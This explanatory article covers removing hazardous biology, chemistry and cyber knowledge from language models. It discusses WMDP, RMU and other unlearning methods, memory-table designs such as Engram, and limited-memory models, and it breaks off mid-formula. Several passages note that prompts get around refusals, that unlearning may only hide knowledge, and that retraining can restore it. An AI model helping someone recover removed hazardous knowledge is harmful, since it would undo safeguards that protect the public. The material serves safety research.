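# Where hazardous knowledge is stored in language models with large memory tables, and whether it can be removed

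## Hazardous knowledge and how it is removed from a language model

As a large language model learns to continue text, it picks up much of the knowledge the text contains. Most of this knowledge is harmless, but some would help a person make a pathogen, a nerve agent or malicious software. A developer who finds such knowledge in a finished model can train the model to refuse questions about it, but users keep finding prompts that get around refusals. Retraining from scratch without the dangerous documents is usually too expensive. The remaining option is to alter the finished model so that it no longer has the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning is hard partly because an ordinary model has no labelled place where a given fact is stored.

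Some newer models keep a large share of their learned numbers in memory tables, big arrays from which the model reads only a few entries for each piece of text. Each entry has an address, so if a developer knew which entry held a dangerous fact, they could blank it and leave everything else alone. The fact could remain, though, if other parts of the model have also learned it.

### The parts of a language model

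Take a harmless fact: Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania. Given the words "Kilimanjaro is a mountain in", a competent model continues with "Tanzania".

The text first becomes a string of tokens, the units that a model reads. A common word is usually one token and a rare one several fragments, so "Kilimanjaro" might enter as "Kil", "iman" and "jaro". Each token starts out as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and this vector is the beginning of the model's running internal state at that position in the text. Researchers call the running state the residual stream, because each layer adds its output to the state and does not replace it. With $x$ for the state at one position, a typical model repeats two steps a few dozen times:

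$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{feedforward}(x)$$

The attention layer moves information between positions. At the word "in", it can retrieve what earlier steps computed about "Kilimanjaro". The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a large grid of numbers, shrinks most of the results, and multiplies what is left by a second grid. In effect, when the state contains certain patterns ("this is Kilimanjaro"), the layer adds others ("East Africa", "Tanzania"). At the end, the model converts the state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Tanzania" should have the highest.

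The numbers in those grids are the model's parameters, or weights, and a small model has several billion. Training sets them through a very long series of tiny adjustments, each making the next token of some document slightly more likely. This procedure does not assign Kilimanjaro to a particular place in the weights. The attention and feed-forward layers process every token and together form the backbone. In many large models, the feed-forward layers are "expert" layers, which are banks of feed-forward blocks of which each token uses a few. A memory table is an addition to the backbone, and each vector stored in it is called a row. The model reads from a few rows and combines the result with its running state, by mechanisms that differ between designs.

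*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) summarizes earlier research that roughly maps factual recall in ordinary models. Information about the subject (Kilimanjaro) is strongest in the earlier layers and information about the object (Tanzania) in the early to middle ones, while the last token of the prompt matters most in the middle to late layers. Even a simple fact therefore involves several positions and many layers. The same research found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant largely preserves these storage locations but considerably changes the internal signals for refusal, so a model that has learned to decline a question probably still has the answer.

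### Hazardous knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

Hazardous knowledge is information that would materially help someone cause mass harm, chiefly in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers usually measure it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released it alongside an unlearning method in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

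WMDP's questions cover precursors to the dangerous material, closely related topics and components of it, such as general methods for reconstructing viruses in the laboratory, because a public test containing real weapons instructions would itself spread hazardous knowledge. WMDP is therefore a proxy. To test how good a proxy it is, Li and colleagues compared scores on the public questions with scores on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored about the same on the two sets before unlearning, and its scores on them were also about the same as each other afterwards.

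Every question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. Current models score far above that. On the chemistry questions, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores from 58.6% to 78.2%, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scoring highest.

A high score does not show that a model is dangerous. Li and colleagues point out that a model may know the separate pieces but lack the reasoning to put them in order, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* adds that the test does not show whether a model would help anyone in an actual conversation. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative, since a model that fails the questions probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. That inference is reasonable for an unaltered model but much weaker for one that someone has altered to lower its score, because the alteration may have left the knowledge in place and only prevented the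 model from using it to choose the correct answer letter.

### Unlearning, editing and localization

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the strict goal of unlearning as making a model trained on a dataset $D$ behave like one trained from scratch on $D$ without $D_u$, the subset it should forget. Training that second model is too expensive at the scale of modern systems, so developers aim for the looser goal of removing the unwanted content and keeping everything else. The goal is even less precise for hazardous knowledge, because the developer wants to remove a whole area of a subject but has only sample documents to show what that area includes.

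Knowledge editing is a narrower task because the editor knows what the new answer should be. Suppose someone wants the model to place Kilimanjaro in Kenya. The edit works if the model now completes "Kilimanjaro is a mountain in" with "Kenya", preferably also when the prompt is paraphrased, and if it still gives the same location for Mont Blanc as before.

To delete the fact, a developer must stop the model from producing "Tanzania" in response to the original sentence, the same question in Swahili, "Which country has Africa's highest mountain?", and a question about the currency a climber needs at the foot of Kilimanjaro. Deletion fails if any prompt still produces the old answer. An edit only has to make the new answer appear, and it can do so by adding a signal for Kenya that outweighs an intact signal for Tanzania. Evidence that a developer can edit a fact is therefore only weak evidence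 that the developer can delete it. The survey *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) makes the same distinction for harmful content: an edited model changes its answer to a specific harmful question, whereas an unlearned model should give out no harmful knowledge.

Editing and unlearning overlap. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) uses editing methods for deletion by making "I don't know" the new answer, which provides the definite target that editing requires. However, a model trained to give that answer to a list of questions may still answer a question that is not on the list. *GROM* (2026) includes a comparison on a benchmark of invented author biographies, in which editing methods that locate a fact and then overwrite it ran quickly but achieved a substantially worse balance between forgetting and retained ability.

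Localization means finding which parts of a model a piece of knowledge depends on. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) run the model on a hazardous question and a matched harmless one, then copy the output of a single component from the harmless run into the hazardous one. If the correct answer becomes less likely, it depended on that component. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the component can make the hazardous answer more likely by itself. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, the top fifth of components accounted for roughly 58% of the total effect and the top two fifths for 79%. The rest of the effect was spread thinly across the remaining components. Das and Roy interpret this pattern as concentrated support but not a strictly local circuit.

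Locating the components a model uses to recall a fact does not guarantee that the fact can be removed completely and without damaging other knowledge. A component that helps recall a fact about Kilimanjaro may also help recall thousands of others. The model may also have a second route to the fact that contributes little while the first one works but could still produce it once the first is removed.

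### How an unlearning method changes the weights

The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses training by adjusting the weights to make the unwanted text less likely. In the experiments in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), it brought WMDP accuracy close to chance but also substantially reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Most methods therefore combine two objectives, one that damages the unwanted knowledge and one that preserves everything else.

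Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues published alongside the benchmark, is the standard historical example. It acts on the running internal state at one chosen layer. Write $M_{\text{new}}(t)$ for that state at token $t$ in the model under alteration and $M_{\text{old}}(t)$ for the state in a frozen copy of the original. RMU changes the weights to make this sum small:

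$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2}_{\text{on hazardous text}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M_{\text{new}}(t) - M_{\text{old}}(t)\rVert^2}_{\text{on ordinary text}}$$

Here $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ sets how much the ordinary text counts. The first term drives the state on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot use. The second keeps the state on ordinary text (Wikipedia articles) where it was. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. If RMU were run on texts about East African geography, the state after "Kilimanjaro" would become meaningless at the chosen layer, but the later layers that help to produce "Tanzania" would keep their old weights.

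RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, and its average MMLU score by one point. Neighbouring subjects suffered more than that average suggests. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would score, so the model lost ordinary virology along with the dangerous kind. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. They also wrote that, because RMU changes only three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

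RMU has not worked well on every newer model. Atil and colleagues score unlearning methods by multiplying forgetting by retained ability, each corrected for guessing. RMU raised that score from 0.28 to 0.40 on Mistral-7B, from which Zephyr-7B was derived. Llama 3.1-8B stayed at 0.29 and Qwen2.5-7B at 0.30, the same scores they had before unlearning.

Das and Roy's method gives a better idea of where scores stand in late 2026. It changes only the components identified by localization, and avoids directions within them that general ability also uses. Averaged over the three WMDP subjects, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent across the whole model lowered the score about as far, to 39.8%, but kept only 87.4% of general performance. With Das and Roy's method, the model still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing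 and retained more than a third of its original margin over that level.

Some reported scores do reach chance. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) lowered the old Zephyr-7B's scores to 24.8% on biology, 24.6% on cybersecurity and 23.9% on chemistry by damping about 1% of the units in each feed-forward layer, though they note that the same knowledge may exist elsewhere in the network. In a side test on harmless exam subjects, their method lowered the economics score to 14.2%. A model that knew no economics would still get about a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing, so the lower score suggests that Zephyr-7B is avoiding the right option or giving malformed answers, more than that it has forgotten the subject.

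Even a model that scores at chance after unlearning may regain the knowledge if it is retrained. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), three rounds of retraining brought one model's score on the biology questions from 26% back up to 51% after a standard unlearning method had been applied, although the paper's own method withstood the retraining. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of the well-known methods it tested could prevent such relearning.

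### Three views and five questions

All of these results come from models without memory tables. There are three views of what a table would change. The first is that a table makes knowledge removable, because the table stores facts while the backbone handles reasoning, so a developer can clear the rows that store a dangerous fact. The second is that knowledge stays spread across the model, because training adjusts the backbone and table together, so clearing rows leaves other copies behind. The third is that a table alone does little to make knowledge removable, and that knowledge ends up in one removable place only if the developer controls which parameters learn from which documents during training.

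The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. Does the memory table hold the facts, or does the backbone hold them as well?
2. Can a developer find the rows that hold a particular fact?
3. When those rows change, does the answer change in every wording, or only in the wording that someone tested?
4. Can a person with access to the model restore what the developer removed?
5. Is dangerous capability made of facts that a table can hold, or does much of it lie in the skill of putting facts to use?

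## How memory tables store and return information

To clear a dangerous fact from a memory table, a developer has to know which rows the model reads when it recalls that fact. The difficulty of finding those rows depends on the rule that selects them, and most current designs use one of two rules. In a memory layer, the model compares its running state with learned keys and reads the rows whose keys match best. In a hashed n-gram table, a fixed formula converts the last few tokens of the text (an n-gram is a run of n tokens) directly into row numbers.

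### Memory layers

A memory layer usually replaces one of the backbone's feed-forward layers and, like any other layer, adds its output to the running state. Each row in its table has a key, a separate vector that labels the row.

The layer multiplies the state $x$ by a learned grid of numbers to get a query $q$. It then scores each key by its inner product with the query, a number that is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and keeps the $k$ rows with the highest scores. A function called softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the rows:

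$$s_i = q \cdot K_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in I} e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{i \in I} w_i V_i$$

$K_i$ is the key of row $i$, $V_i$ is the row itself, and $I$ is the set of $k$ selected rows. If the layer kept three rows with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights in the output would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

At the end of "Kilimanjaro is a mountain in", the running state may combine the mountain's name with information that a place should come next. A row that matches such a state could push the model towards "Tanzania", but the design does not reserve a row for that purpose. Training adjusts the keys, the rows and the query grid together with the backbone. Within the table, a training document changes only the rows that the model read while processing it, but it also changes the backbone parameters that processed it.

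Scoring every key would be slow, because a table with a million rows would need a million comparisons for each token. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, avoided most of this work by building each key from two half-keys. Two lists of 1,024 half-keys yield 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 pairs, and each pair is the key of one row. The layer cuts the query in half too, and searches in three steps:

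1. It compares the first half of the query with the first list and the second half with the second list. These 2,048 comparisons use half-length vectors, so they cost as much as 1,024 full ones.
2. It keeps the best 32 half-keys from each list, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 candidate pairs.
3. It adds up the two half-scores of each candidate and keeps the 32 pairs with the highest totals.

The shortcut finds the same rows as a full search. A key's score is the sum of its two half-scores, so if a half-key is not among the top 32 in its list, 32 others would score higher with the same partner. Lample and colleagues estimate that the shortcut reduces the computation by about a factor of a thousand for a table of this size.

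Product keys also affect how a developer could disable a row. Each half-key belongs to 1,024 rows, so altering both halves of a row's key would disturb the lookup of 2,046 other rows. The developer could instead overwrite the row's contents, which leaves the other rows unchanged.

A single lookup can draw on many rows. In their main experiments, Lample and colleagues ran four searches in parallel on the same table, each with its own query and half-keys. Each search returned 32 rows, so one token could draw on 128, and the searches rarely returned the same rows. The layer could therefore produce a fact by combining small contributions from dozens of rows, none of which contains the fact by itself.

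The tables in that work had about 262,000 rows. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta (2024) built far larger ones. They kept the product keys, split the table across several graphics processors and wrote their own lookup code, which ran about six times faster than the standard version. They also multiplied each number in the output by a factor computed from the running state, so that the same rows could have different effects in different contexts. Their largest table had 64 million rows and 128 billion parameters, and was attached to a backbone of only 1.3 billion parameters. In another run, they attached a 64-billion-parameter table to an 8-billion-parameter backbone.

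Berges and colleagues also let three layers at different depths read from one shared table. This complicates removal because a row that helps with one kind of lookup in an early layer may help with another in a later layer, and clearing it affects both. Performance fell when they replaced more than about three feed-forward layers with memory layers, and they concluded that a model needs both.

### Engram and hashed n-gram tables

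Engram is the best-known hashed n-gram table. Cheng, Tian and colleagues from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University introduced it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (January 2026). They reasoned that much of language consists of fixed local patterns, such as names and stock phrases, which an ordinary model wastes several layers piecing together but a table could supply in one step.

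Suppose the model has just read "Alexander the Great", with each word as one token. Engram first merges tokens that differ only in form. A tokenizer usually gives "Great", "great" and " great" (with a space in front) three unrelated numbers, and Engram maps them all to one. In the 128,000-token vocabulary that Cheng and colleagues used, 54 variants of the letter "a" become one entry, and merging shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. Engram uses the merged tokens only for the table lookup, and the backbone still receives the original tokens.

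At the position of "Great", Engram takes the two n-grams that end there, the 2-gram "the great" and the 3-gram "alexander the great". With roughly 99,000 merged tokens, there are nearly a quadrillion possible 3-grams, far too many for each to have its own row. Engram therefore uses a hash, a fixed formula that converts the token numbers into a row number in the table. Unrelated n-grams sometimes collide, meaning they get the same row. To limit the effect of collisions, Engram has eight hash heads for each n-gram length, each with its own formula and table. Two n-grams that collide under one formula will rarely collide under the other seven.

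The two n-grams thus select 16 rows. Engram joins them end to end into one vector $e$. In the 27-billion-parameter model that Cheng and colleagues trained, $e$ has 1,280 numbers, so each row contributes 80 of them.

So far the result depends only on the three words, and "Alexander the Great" could be a king, a racehorse or a pub. Engram therefore checks $e$ against the running state $x$, which by this point also contains information from earlier in the text. Two learned grids turn $e$ into a key and a value, and the match between the key and the state sets a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

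$$k = W_K e, \qquad v = W_V e, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(x) \cdot \text{norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, $d$ is the number of entries in the state, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a number between 0 and 1. If the fraction in brackets is 3, the gate is about 0.95 and nearly all of the value passes, while at −3 the gate is about 0.05 and almost none of it does.

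The model then adds the result to the running state:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v + \text{conv}(\alpha v)$$

The last term is a small convolution, which mixes in gated values from three, six and nine tokens earlier. Removing it made little difference in tests by Cheng and colleagues. After this step, the layer's attention and expert blocks run as usual. The 27-billion-parameter model uses Engram at the 2nd and 15th of its 30 layers. Its backbone keeps four parallel copies of the running state, each with its own gate, but all four read from the same rows.

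In Cheng and colleagues' plots of sample sentences, the gates opened widely at the last word of "Alexander the Great" and of "Princess of Wales", as designed. The plots illustrate this behavior but don't measure it across a large body of text. They show the gates that best matched recognizable phrases, and some other gates showed no pattern a person could interpret.

A table of this kind relies on the backbone to move information between tokens, as the Kilimanjaro sentence shows. If the name is split into "Kil", "iman" and "jaro", the 3-gram at "jaro" covers the whole name, and its rows can supply facts about the mountain. But the model has to produce "Tanzania" at "in", where the 3-gram is "a mountain in" and the rows are the same whether the sentence is about Kilimanjaro or Mont Blanc. Anything the table contributed about Kilimanjaro entered the running state several tokens earlier, and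 the attention layers have to carry it forward to "in".

### What the address of a row depends on

An Engram address depends on the text and on nothing else. A developer can take a list of phrases, apply the merging and the hash formulas, and write down every row that those phrases will ever select, without running the model. A different hashed table makes the arithmetic especially easy to follow. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, compute the row for a 2-gram like this:

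$$\text{row} = (t_{\text{current}} + t_{\text{previous}} \times V) \bmod M$$

$V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $M$ is the number of rows, and "mod" means the remainder after division. For example, suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, "the" is number 12, "great" is number 7, and the table has 5,003 rows. The row for "the great" is the remainder when 12 × 1,000 + 7 = 12,007 is divided by 5,003, which is 2,001. The formula has no learned parts, so further training can change what row 2,001 contains but not which phrases lead to it.

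A memory-layer address depends on the model's internal state. To find out which rows the model reads for "Alexander the Great", a developer has to run it on sentences that contain the phrase and record the rows it selects. The rows may differ from one sentence to the next, because the state at "Great" also reflects the words before the phrase. They may also change if someone trains the backbone further, since the same sentence would produce a different state and a different query.

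This dependence on the state could help with removal. If an English and a Swahili question about Kilimanjaro produce similar states, a memory layer may read the same rows for both, and clearing those rows would deal with both wordings. A hashed n-gram table uses different rows for different words, apart from chance collisions, so the developer has to anticipate each wording. Even for a phrase on the list, the developer can only tell from the address which rows the model will read. The gate and the later layers' use of the result still depend on context.

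Lngram, short for "latent n-gram", falls between the two designs. In *Lngram*, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) objected that Engram's addresses depend on how a tokenizer splits text, and that images have no such tokens. Their method makes its own symbols from the running state. It multiplies the state by a learned grid, records a one for each result above zero and a zero for the rest, and cuts the resulting string into groups of four bits. Each group is a symbol with 16 possible values, and from one token to the next it forms a sequence, much as words form a sentence.

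Within each group, Lngram looks up the last two symbols and the last three. There are 16² = 256 possible pairs and 16³ = 4,096 possible triples, few enough for every combination to have its own row, so the method needs no hash. A gate like Engram's then controls how much of the retrieved information enters the model.

Zheng and colleagues describe this lookup as exact, meaning that no two symbol sequences share a row. Different texts can still produce the same symbols, and must do so very often, since each group has only 4,096 triples. For a developer who wants to find a fact, Lngram is more like a memory layer than like Engram. A fixed formula maps symbols to rows, but the symbols come from the running state, so nobody can list them without running the model.

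Zheng and colleagues also added Lngram to already trained models, then trained only the added parts on text from a specialist field. The resulting models performed almost as well in that field as fully retrained models. Because the backbone stayed fixed, anything the model learned from the specialist text had to be in the added parts, and a developer could remove it by detaching them. When tables and backbone train together from the start, the backbone may also learn some of this knowledge, so detaching the tables may not remove all of it.

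### Keeping the table in ordinary computer memory

The graphics processors that run language models have fast but limited memory. An Nvidia H800 has 80 gigabytes, while a table with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The host computer can have far more memory, though it is slower, and a lookup table can be stored there because each token needs only a few of its rows.

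Ordinary memory would still slow the model down if the processor had to wait for each row. Engram avoids most of the waiting because its addresses depend only on the text. As soon as the next token is known, the host computer can work out the row numbers and start sending the rows while the processor is still computing the first layer, so they arrive in time for the second.

Cheng and colleagues measured how much throughput falls when a table of 100 billion parameters is held entirely in host memory. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, it fell from 6,316 to 6,140 tokens per second, a loss of 2.8%. With a 4-billion-parameter backbone, the loss was 1.9%. Every row in this test was fetched from host memory. A real system could do better by keeping the rows for common phrases on the processor, since a small share of n-grams accounts for most of the lookups. The rarest rows could be stored on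 a solid-state disk.

A memory layer benefits less from this trick because the model cannot select rows until it has computed the running state at that layer. Berges and colleagues kept their tables on the graphics processors. Zheng and colleagues suggest host memory for Lngram, even though its addresses also become available late. They report that the added delay is small because the model fetches only the rows it selects.

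The rows of a table in host memory are learned parameters, although engineers often call such a table "external", and no one can tell what information a row holds by reading it. By contrast, a person can search for a dangerous document in a text store, the database of passages that a retrieval model uses, and delete it. Moving a table from one kind of memory to another makes it easier to copy, replace or switch off as a whole, but does not make its contents easier to interpret.

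### Tables built offline

In two recent designs, developers fill the table before the model uses it, and each row corresponds to a human-readable phrase.

In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) fill the table using another model that is already trained. They collect the most frequent 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams in a body of text, a million of each. They run the trained model on each phrase and save its internal state at the last token as the row for that phrase. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the trained model, the three million rows take up about 12 gigabytes for each layer that uses them. The new model then trains with this table frozen, and learns only how to convert the rows into a form it can use and how far to open the gate. When several phrases match, the model uses the row for the longest, so "alexander the great" takes priority over "the great".

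The table has an explicit list of phrases, so a developer could remove the hazardous ones before training begins, but that alone would not keep the knowledge out of the new model. When no phrase on the list matches, Memory Grafting falls back on an ordinary Engram table, which learns from the training text. If a developer deleted the row for a toxin's name, the model would look the name up in the trainable table, which could learn about the toxin from any document that mentions it. The developer would also have to screen the training documents, and that screening would provide most of the protection.

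*TF-Engram* (Ma, Jiang and two co-authors, 2026) builds a memory table for an existing language model without any training. It collects phrases from web pages, encyclopedias and scientific texts, and uses a separate model to turn each phrase into a vector. These vectors become the rows of the table, and the language model's weights do not change. Each phrase, such as "quantum field theory", has a row that no other phrase shares. The table quickly becomes too large for the graphics processor's memory, so the system keeps rarely used rows on a disk. Reading from a disk is slow, so a small extra component uses one of the model's later layers to guess the next token and requests the likely rows early.

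In this design, a developer can choose the source texts, inspect the list of phrases and delete any row, and there is no trainable fallback table that could relearn what is missing. However, screening the rows would control only what the table adds, and any hazardous knowledge that the underlying model had already learned would remain in its weights. Ma and Jiang attached their table to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model already trained on a huge amount of text. The table raised the model's average score on ten benchmarks from 57.6 to 59.4, so the model had most of its ability without the table.

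Both papers aim for larger and cheaper memory, and screening for hazardous content would be a new use of their methods.

### Released models that use memory tables

At least three released models have large memory tables, all of them hashed n-gram tables. The oldest is LongCat-Flash-Lite, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, which Liu and colleagues describe in a January 2026 paper. Alibaba's Qwen team followed in August with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, described in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). In September, DeepSeek put Engram into a much larger model, which it describes in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

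| Model | Backbone parameters | Table parameters | Table's share of the total | Where the retrieved rows enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 37.1 billion | 31.4 billion | 46% | At the input, without a gate |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 51 billion | 29% | At the 2nd layer, through a gate |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 196 billion | 26% | At the 2nd and 15th layers, through gates |

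LongCat-Flash-Lite has the simplest design. It averages the rows for the current n-grams with the ordinary vector for the current token, and the running state starts from the result. It has no gate, so the rows enter in full whatever the context. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the output of the first attention layer was about ten times as large as the vector it was added to, so the table had little influence. They fixed this by scaling up the table's contribution. Parameter counts alone are therefore not enough to judge how much a model relies on its table. Liu and colleagues also advise against giving a table more than half of a model's parameters, because beyond that point additional experts help more.

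Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps its table in host memory and reads from it at a single layer. The Qwen team tried several positions for that layer. They also tried splitting the same number of parameters across two layers and merging equivalent tokens, as Engram does, but neither brought a consistent benefit. Without merging, "Ricin" and "ricin" select different rows, so a list of hazardous rows has to include the rows for every combination of capitals and spaces.

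DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash follows the original Engram design closely. It drops the convolution, which *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes as not worth the added complexity, and looks up 4-grams as well as 2-grams and 3-grams. Two layers use Engram. Each has eight hash heads for each of the three n-gram lengths, and each head has its own table of about 16 million rows. The model therefore reads 48 rows per token out of roughly 770 million, and each row holds 256 numbers. Because DeepSeek has published the weights, anyone with enough hardware can find the 48 rows for a given phrase, overwrite them and test what information the model can still produce.

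## The view that separate memory makes knowledge removable

On the first of the three views, a developer can remove a fact by deleting its entry, because the model stores its facts separately from the part that reasons. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) write that with a separate store, "forgetting reduces to deleting entries". They want models whose "knowledge is fully modular and controllable, and can be added or deleted easily". Their example is a restaurant chain's customer service assistant, which doesn't need to know about prescription medicine or real estate law.

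The case is clearest for models that consult a text store, whose entries a person can read.

### Early retrieval models

In kNN-LM (2020), the store has an entry for every position in a large body of text. The entry pairs the model's internal state at that position with the token that came next. While writing, the system finds the entries whose states are most like the current one, and mixes the tokens they suggest with the network's own prediction:

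$$p(\text{next token}) = \lambda\, p_{\text{store}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{network}}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the weight given to the store's prediction. Suppose it is 0.25, and after "Kilimanjaro is a mountain in" the store gives "Tanzania" a probability of 0.9 and the network gives it 0.6. The mixture is then 0.675. If a developer deletes every passage about Kilimanjaro, the store's probability may drop to zero, but the mixture would still be 0.45, and "Tanzania" would probably still be the top answer. The network learned the fact from its own training text, and deleting passages from the store does not change the network's weights.

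RETRO (2022) has the same weakness. It retrieves passages similar to the text so far and feeds them into the network through extra attention layers. Training with retrieval can reduce how much a network memorizes, but RETRO's network still learns to predict ordinary text, including the facts in it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), now the usual way to connect a model to documents, the system puts the retrieved passages into the prompt. Zhao and colleagues point out that a RAG model typically falls back on the knowledge in its weights when retrieval returns nothing.

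SILO deals with this by training the network on text that carries little legal risk and putting riskier text, such as copyrighted books, only in the store. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk et al., 2025) cites SILO as evidence that a model can miss whole sources in training and still predict text competitively if retrieval supplies them. Deleting a book from the store removes the model's only copy of it, but the network may still have learned facts in the book from other documents it was trained on.

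### Limited-memory language models

A limited-memory language model (LMLM) separates facts from the rest of the text, sentence by sentence. Zhao and colleagues introduced the design in May 2025 as the "large memory language model", and changed "large" to "limited" in the 2026 version.

Before training, an annotating model goes through the training text and inserts a database lookup in front of each fact it recognizes. A fact here has three parts: an entity, a relation and a value. The Kilimanjaro sentence would become:

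> Kilimanjaro is a mountain in [Kilimanjaro, country → Tanzania] Tanzania.

The three-part fact also goes into the database. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, annotated the first 1,000 documents. Because it could read ahead, some of its lookups were for facts that the preceding text gave no reason to look up. Zhao and colleagues used a second, deliberately undertrained model to find the least predictable tenth of the lookups, and discarded them. They then trained a third model on the cleaned sample and used it to annotate the whole corpus, about three billion tokens of Wikipedia. The resulting database has 54.6 million facts.

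Training then minimizes the usual prediction error, with one change:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token $x_t$ after reading the tokens before it. The switch $m_t$ is 0 for the value inside a lookup and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 everywhere else. In ordinary training, a model that gave "Tanzania" a probability of 0.01 would incur an error of $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$, and training would adjust the weights to reduce it. Enough such adjustments make the model memorize the fact. In an LMLM, the first "Tanzania" in the annotated sentence adds no error. The second counts toward the error, but the model has just read the word inside the lookup and can copy it. Training therefore does little to make the weights store where Kilimanjaro is. It does teach the model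 to start a lookup at this point and request Kilimanjaro's country.

When the trained model writes, it produces the query "Kilimanjaro, country" and pauses. The system turns the query into a vector, finds the stored fact with the most similar vector, and inserts its value into the text. If nothing in the database is similar enough, it inserts "unknown". The model then continues writing.

Zhao and colleagues found that this separation improved small models. Their 382-million-parameter LMLM scored 31.9% on FactScore, which measures the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 14.0%, and Llama 2 7B, about 18 times larger, scored 34.0%. LMLMs and ordinary models did about equally well on five tests of general language understanding. Moving more facts into the database also improved text prediction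 and factual accuracy, so a developer who wants removable knowledge does not have to accept a worse model, at least at this size.

Many facts do not fit the three-part format of entity, relation and value. *CO-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) drops this format and treats any short stretch of text that answers a question as a fact. The annotators write the question as well. The model now emits a single marker instead of a query in words, and the system uses the model's internal state at that marker as the query. During training, a second error term pulls this state towards the model's state after reading the matching question ("Which country is Kilimanjaro in?") and away from its states for unrelated questions.

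A memory layer selects its rows in a similar way, but those rows are lists of numbers, while each entry in Co-LMLM's store is readable text with a link to its source document. Feldman and colleagues built one store of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, and another of 2.2 billion entries from Wikipedia and a large sample of educational web pages.

### Forgetting invented authors

Both teams tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors are invented, facts about them can't appear in a model's earlier training data, so a researcher controls exactly what the model learns about them. The researcher trains one model on all 4,000 question-answer pairs and then tries to make it forget some of them. The researcher also trains a second model, called the retain model, on only the pairs that the first should keep, and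 uses it as the standard for successful forgetting. Both teams used a forget set of 5%, or 200 questions about ten authors.

TOFU measures "forget quality" with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model's outputs on the forgotten questions with those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. The test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models really behaved alike. A p-value of 0.001 is strong evidence that the models still differ. By convention, a value above 0.05 counts as successful forgetting, although finding no clear difference is weaker than showing that there is none. A separate score, model utility, combines three measures of answer quality on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts.

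For this test, Zhao and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an existing model with about one billion parameters, rather than one of their own small models. They trained it briefly on annotated Wikipedia text so that it learned to make lookups, and then on an annotated version of TOFU. To remove the ten authors, they deleted those authors' entries from the database.

The comparison method was Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which changes the weights of an ordinary model. NPO lowers the probability of the answers that the model should forget. Write $\rho$ for the probability of such an answer in the altered model divided by its probability in the original. NPO minimizes

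$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right)$$

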